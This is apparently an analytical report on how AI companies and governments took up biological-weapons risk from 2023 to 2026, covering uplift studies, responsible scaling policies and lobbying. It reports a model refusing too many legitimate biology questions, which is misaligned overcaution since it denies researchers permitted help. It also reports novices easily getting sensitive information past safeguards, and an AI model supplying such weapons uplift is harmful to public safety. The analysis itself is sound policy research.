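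Anthropic had better evidence than the public did. Gryphon's comparison with older versions of the models did not measure uplift, but it was a decent reason to expect trouble, and outsiders could not have repeated it because only a developer can provide those versions. Officials had no equivalent unless they had run classified tests, and none are publicly known. On their own, they could read a few academic warnings, try a chatbot that refused to answer, and draw on their existing fear of biological weapons. That might have made them uneasy. It seems less likely to have made biology the first example of a major risk in the commitments, or to have led Vice President Harris to warn, two days after the executive order, of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions" (quoted in Semafor).

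The evidence makes influence more likely than independent discovery, and the influence probably came from people who had seen the private tests. It doesn't show whether they were company staff or advisers, because Gryphon produced or judged so much of it. Gryphon tested Claude for Anthropic, supplied two of the eight judges for RAND, and wrote and marked the questions for OpenAI. Its head also briefed the White House. A company and an official who each sought expert opinion in 2023 could easily have received the same opinion from Gryphon.

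### Whether the warnings served the companies

Weak evidence also gave critics more reason to suspect that the focus on catastrophe served leading AI companies, a suspicion Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Several biosecurity researchers said much the same in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, and one called the network's spread through Washington "an epic infiltration".

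The argument has some force because the remedies suited some companies better than others. If a model might teach someone to make a weapon, it seems sensible to license its developer, test it before release and restrict free downloads. Licences and tests favour large companies, and limits on open models favour those that charge for access. By November 2023, according to Semafor, people had repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open models.

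Titus had a different worry. He told senators that fear could itself lead to a disaster if unnecessary limits on AI delayed new medicines and better crops and people died as a result. He did not accuse the companies of anything, but if he was right, a false alarm would harm society even if everyone who raised it was sincere.

The companies' best reply is that they were acting on a trend. Amodei gave the Senate a forecast, and reporters treated it as one. Kasperowicz (2023), in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, wrote that the danger could be just a few years away. Casagrande answered the doubters in Semafor by pointing to how fast the models were improving. On this view, a study that finds no uplift from the models of 2023 doesn't refute the warning, which was about what later models could do.

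This reply is sound within its limits, but it was also convenient for a company, which could use it to warn about AI while continuing to sell its current model as safe. It was hard to check in 2023 because the most direct evidence for the trend was Gryphon's comparison with older models. Casagrande described that comparison publicly only in December and did not give scores.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the charge of self-interest very neatly. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing, which is an odd position for a company that was using biology to obtain it. OpenAI published a study that made its model look less dangerous, and applied a correction that helped to make it look that way. A company trying to frighten Congress into regulation would have done better to leave the correction out. (OpenAI also had a product to protect, so the result was not against its interests.)

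Doubters had interests as well. DailyAI quoted Yann LeCun of Meta as objecting that the laboratory work is the hard part. Meta stood to lose from limits on open models, but that doesn't make him wrong about laboratories. Likewise, Anthropic's interests don't show whether it was right about the trend, but they are a good reason to make the evidence public so that people with different interests can check it.

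### What later models show about the trend

Later models have largely confirmed the trend for knowledge and planning, though not as soon as 2024, which Casagrande had thought possible. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that the company's newest model gave novices some uplift in planning, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic did not find plans with far fewer critical failures until it tested Claude Opus 4 later that year. That was about two years after Amodei's testimony, at the early end of his forecast.

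RAND researchers also changed their position. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. However, it relied on examples of what models could explain, so it has the old problem that good answers don't measure uplift.

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much chatbots help novices with biology, and got very different results from models of about the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Biologists had taken four of the same tests with the internet but no chatbots, and the novices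 with chatbots beat them on three. The chatbots often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting everything they could out of them. Safeguards did little to stop the novices, as about 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safeguards. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone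 was in.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. But chatbot users got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, and their best estimate was that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

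| Study | Models | Participants | Task | Result with a chatbot, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | 12 main teams of three | Plan an attack on paper | 0.22 points lower out of 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer five research questions | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for biologists, 0.25 for students |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly 2025 | 57 novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
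| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | Carry out laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

Only the result from Zhang and colleagues was statistically significant. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the laboratory trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed a real effect. Specialists had overestimated both how easy the work was and how much chatbots would help, predicting that 27% of chatbot users and 12% of the others would finish. That is a reason to be careful with expert predictions of uplift, including those that officials heard in 2023.

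In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that the need for hands-on skill will not always stop novices, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which studies the biological risks of AI, so they have a stake in the question, but the laboratory trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the people without chatbots managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher.

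Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness may have been due to the chatbots' bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. By the original count, 56 chatbot users had requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. About 41% of those 29 succeeded. They may have been the more able participants, so their success rate doesn't show how the others would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that trials with newer models could find more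 uplift.

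## Whether official pressure changed what the companies did

If governments led the turn to biosecurity, companies should have started testing for biological misuse after officials asked, and lost interest when officials did. If companies led, they should have started before officials asked and continued after officials lost interest. If outside advisers led, rival companies' policies should share features that came from the same specialists. Official pressure rose in 2023 and fell in early 2025, so there is some evidence on all three explanations.

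### What the seven signatories were doing by October 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for biological misuse before they signed the White House commitments in July 2023, so the pledge can't be why they began. The other five signatories are a better test of the pledge's effect. In September, the UK government asked companies to describe their safety practices ahead of the Bletchley summit, and all seven signatories answered. The questions that Amazon reproduced in its answer do not mention biology, so a company that brought it up was probably thinking of the July pledge or its own worries.

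The clearest sign of official influence comes from Inflection, a start-up that made a personal chatbot. In June 2023 it published a technical memo on how its first model scored on standard benchmarks. By the end of October, according to Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), it had worked with outside specialists to investigate whether its models posed a biosecurity risk. It wrote that this kind of testing was growing, "consistent with the July voluntary commitments", and that it was expanding its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It did not say when the biosecurity work began, which may have been before July.

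Microsoft also cited the July pledge. It was preparing to have independent experts test any powerful new models it trained itself, including for biosecurity. For frontier models it relied on OpenAI. The two companies had set up a joint safety board in 2021 to review such models before release, and the board had reviewed GPT-4, which had gone through biological tests. Microsoft pointed out that they had done this well before any regulation or outside commitment required it.

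Google DeepMind was further behind. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the tests it ran on its released language models as focused on content safety, fairness and inclusion. The company was still developing tests for biosecurity, manipulation, cyberattacks and self-replication, and thought that the models of the time were unlikely to need them. The pledge may have sped up this work, but Google DeepMind was already aware of the danger. It had consulted biosecurity experts about AlphaFold, and two of its staff had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*.

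Amazon's case shows that signing the White House commitments could change little. In July, Amazon welcomed the commitments, including the one to test for "bio". Three months later, it sent the UK government a paper that did not mention biological risk. Amazon reported that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with access to the internet alone. That is the right comparison for measuring uplift, but Amazon did not say which dangers it had compared. It had not broken its promise, because the White House text names Titan among the existing models that the commitments did not cover.

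Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also presents the company's work as following the White House commitments. But Meta could have written the same thing if it had already been testing its models for weapons risks, so the document doesn't show that the commitments changed what the company did.

In the first three months, the pledge seems to have produced more plans than finished tests at the slower companies. Official pressure may not explain the whole gap between early and late companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most capable models, so they had more reason to look for dangerous knowledge and were more likely to find it.

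Official pressure also seems to have widened what OpenAI did. In its paper for the summit, OpenAI (2023) reported testing whether DALL-E 3, an image generator, could produce diagrams and visual instructions that would help with CBRN weapons. It described these tests as "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". The testers found minimal risk, partly because the model was inaccurate on these subjects. Since signing the commitments, OpenAI had also started a working group with other leading companies on how to warn one another confidentially about dangerous capabilities, with CBRN among its first subjects.

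### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

On 19 September 2023, two months after the White House announcement, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to stop training or hold back a model if it became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

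Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model at this level might give information about biological weapons, but the information would be either too unreliable to be useful or not much better than what a search engine would find. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic chose to build tests for biological weapons before other kinds of misuse. It judged a model's level by what the model could do without safeguards, because someone who stole the model could probably remove them for less than 1% of the training cost.

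A company that tests only finished models may discover a danger too late. Anthropic therefore promised to test each model during training, every time its effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. It also aimed to set its warning signs so that a model that triggered them would need about six times more effective computing power to become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning signs at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level. This works only if the warning signs are set correctly, and Anthropic admitted that such tests were hard to design and that experts disagreed about the threats.

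The policy goes well beyond what officials had asked for. In July the companies had promised to test their models, but not to do anything in particular if a test went badly. When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it contrasted its promise not to release a level 3 model that showed any meaningful potential for catastrophic misuse with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". It wrote that the level 2 measures overlapped significantly with the White House commitments, but those measures mostly described what it was already doing.

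Anthropic got the basic design from outside advisers. It credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, with originating the framework that inspired its own. It also named Paul Christiano, who was developing the framework with ARC Evals. To learn how to protect its models from theft, it consulted researchers who were preparing a RAND report. It gave officials less credit, for "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Anthropic seems to have decided on its own to start with biology, since it described the new tests as a more systematic version of the study it had just done.

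British officials were asking for something similar that same month. Under the heading "responsible capability scaling", they asked each company when it would consider it unsafe to keep releasing or developing a model. The heading closely resembles ARC Evals' term, and Christiano sat on the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce. He or his colleagues may well have given the idea to both Anthropic and the British government, as one would expect if advisers led the turn.

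### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tied its policy more openly to official demands. In October 2023 it announced a team to track catastrophic risks, including CBRN weapons. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, opens with the July commitments and mentions the company's contributions to the British summit. The team's policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), followed on 18 December. In it, OpenAI called the policy "one more way" of meeting those commitments and praised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. Officials may therefore have affected when OpenAI wrote its policy and how it presented it, but ARC Evals and Anthropic had already shown what such a policy could look like.

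OpenAI graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from low to critical. It scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and used the second score to decide whether it could release the model.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable help with weapons | No better than a search engine, or too unreliable to use | Low: about as useful as textbooks and search engines. Medium: helps existing experts make a known threat |
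| Help that triggers restrictions | Level 3: substantially raises the risk of catastrophe | High: helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training make one |
| Condition for release | World-class experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model | Safeguards bring the score down to medium or below |
| Condition for further training | Security for the next level is ready | Safeguards keep the score at high or below |

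OpenAI's definition of high risk covers users who have taken an introductory university course in biology. Amodei had warned senators about a similar kind of person in July. OpenAI and Anthropic were rivals, but within five months they had settled on much the same danger and a similar kind of rule for it.

### How a deadline reached the slower companies

Most of the other large developers did not write such policies until officials set a deadline. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave the companies until the next summit, in France.

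That summit took place in February 2025. About a week before it, Meta published a policy covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that several more policies would follow within days, as companies tried "to look like they're meeting" the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind updated its framework on 4 February, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Amazon, which had left biology out of its paper for Britain, also wrote a policy, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. It sets thresholds for critical capabilities and describes how in-house experts and outside firms test for them.

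So many publications so close to a deadline are good evidence that official pressure worked on these companies, but it worked only partly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had none. Officials also don't seem to have decided what went into the policies. METR found that the ones it studied in August 2024 all used the approach that ARC Evals had developed, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

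The deadline may also have changed Meta's documentation more than its practices. Meta's *Responsible AI* describes tests of Llama 3, a model from 2024, for risks including weapons, so Meta was testing for these risks before it published a framework.

### What happened when the pressure fell

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the legal duty to report safety tests. This created a rough natural experiment, because if the companies had been acting mainly to satisfy the White House, they now had much less reason to continue.

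The White House also lost most of its biosecurity experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reports that, according to former officials, as many as 30 people there had worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. At times under Trump, nobody there worked on it full-time. The staff who filled the gap included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. Trump also ordered a new version of the policy on screening DNA orders, due by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later. A White House official called the old policy inadequate and said the administration was strengthening it.

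The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* warns against reading too much into the reorganisation. Two offices had previously split the subject, and the administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, which already handled other biodefence work. But the think tank agreed that the cuts had left the White House with too few people.

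| Date | Officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the executive order | |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI summit | Meta publishes a policy; Google DeepMind updates its own |
| March 2025 | | Anthropic reports new biology tests and prepares stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic switches on those safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI plan warns that AI could help people make pathogens | OpenAI hosts more than 50 government experts to discuss biological defence |
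| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on reviewing models for cyber risk | Four AI chiefs ask Congress for a law on DNA screening |
| July 2026 | A new research policy sets up a group to monitor AI and biology | |
| August 2026 | The White House works to rebuild its biological defences | Anthropic loosens restrictions on biology questions |

The companies continued their biosecurity work after the American government revoked the order. In February 2025, weeks after the revocation, OpenAI wrote in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that it remained committed to the pledges it had made at Bletchley and Seoul. In March, Anthropic described a year of further work on biology and said that its models were getting closer to level 3. Four months after the revocation, it tightened its biological safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4, adding software that monitors conversations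 in real time and blocks a narrow class of dangerous answers.

The experiment has a serious flaw, because official pressure never disappeared. The companies no longer had a legal duty, but the British institute kept testing models, and so did its American counterpart, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026).

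A company's continued work on biosecurity also doesn't show why it started. Suppose a company hires three biologists because of a government pledge. Two years later, the biologists have written tests, managers expect the results and customers have read the policy. The company may well keep the biologists after the government loses interest, even though it wouldn't have hired them without the pledge.

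### The order of June 2026

When the Trump administration returned to overseeing models, it did so because of hacking. Claude Mythos alarmed officials who had opposed such oversight, and they began to plan it. Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government 30 days to review a powerful new model before release. As mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, a biosecurity newsletter, described it, the review is voluntary and classified, and biology is outside its scope. (That month officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, so companies may not have felt entirely free to refuse.)

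Officials put biology first among the national security risks in 2023 but left it out in 2026, when models contained far more biological knowledge. The companies kept biology in their policies throughout. The change suggests that officials' priorities depended on which danger had alarmed them most recently. That weakens the view that governments led, at least if leading means having a steady concern of one's own.

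Officials returned to the subject that summer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that the July policy on high-risk research directed the White House science office to bring agencies together to monitor AI and biology, but did not ban computer-only research on new biological agents. OpenAI held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. As in 2023, a company was explaining the danger to officials, though this time the officials may have requested the briefings.

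### Where the companies relaxed

The companies' policies did not simply get stricter. OpenAI's original rule allowed it to release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The later *Preparedness Framework* allows it to release a model with high capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Outsiders will find that harder to check because it depends more on OpenAI's judgement. Companies that write their own rules can also change them, whatever they promised earlier, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and version 3.0 followed in February 2026, with a new structure meant to deal with practical problems, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

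The clearest case of a company loosening its restrictions came in August 2026, when Anthropic relaxed those on its most powerful model after researchers complained that it refused too many legitimate questions about biology. The White House was taking more interest in biological risk at the time, so falling official pressure is a poor explanation for the change. Anthropic seems to have been responding to its users.

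### Lobbying for a biosecurity law

By 2026 the companies were pressing the government to act. In June, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their orders and customers. They warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". The letter came within about a week of the order that left biology out.

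This is good evidence that the companies now care about biosecurity without official prompting, but supporting the law required little of them, because DNA sellers would do the screening and the AI companies would not have to change their models. On the day the letter came out, OpenAI also announced a programme giving trusted users access to its biodefence tools, and the newsletter's author suspected that the publicity was coordinated. He still thought the law was an obviously good idea.

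The letter also fits the view that advisers led, because two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it. The government had not abandoned the idea of screening, since the White House's AI plan proposed strengthening it. Anthropic had praised that proposal in September 2025.

### Other reasons the safeguards lasted

New rules may now make it harder for companies to drop their safety policies. METR's 2025 edition refers to California's Senate Bill 53 and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. These don't explain why the policies began, since OpenAI and Anthropic wrote theirs in 2023, before either text existed. Anthropic also switched on its stronger safeguards before California passed its law. The European rules could still have had some effect in advance, because companies knew they were coming.

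Fear of lawsuits and disgrace is harder to test. A company whose chatbot helped with a biological attack would face both under any president. That risk could easily explain why safeguards outlasted the executive order, but it was the same in 2022 as in 2025, so it can't explain why companies tightened safeguards when they did.

Rising model capability best explains the timing of the companies' changes. Anthropic added its strongest protections in response to its tests of Claude Opus 4, and in September 2025 it was still applying them only to that family of models. That summer, OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its own threshold for high biological capability. Both companies evaluated their own models, but the changes followed the test results much more closely than they followed events in Washington.

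OpenAI's revisions also make it less likely that the company kept tracking biology out of habit. In 2023 it tracked persuasion and nuclear and radiological risks alongside biology. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it later moved persuasion out of the framework and made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for further research. If it had been keeping categories out of habit, it would probably have kept persuasion too.

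Capability can't be the whole explanation, however. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, appeared in its tests to lack the same kinds of protection. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI competes with the developers of those models and safeguards are easy to strip from downloadable models. But it suggests that developers need a reason beyond a model's capability to add safeguards, such as regulators they expect to face or a reputation they could lose.
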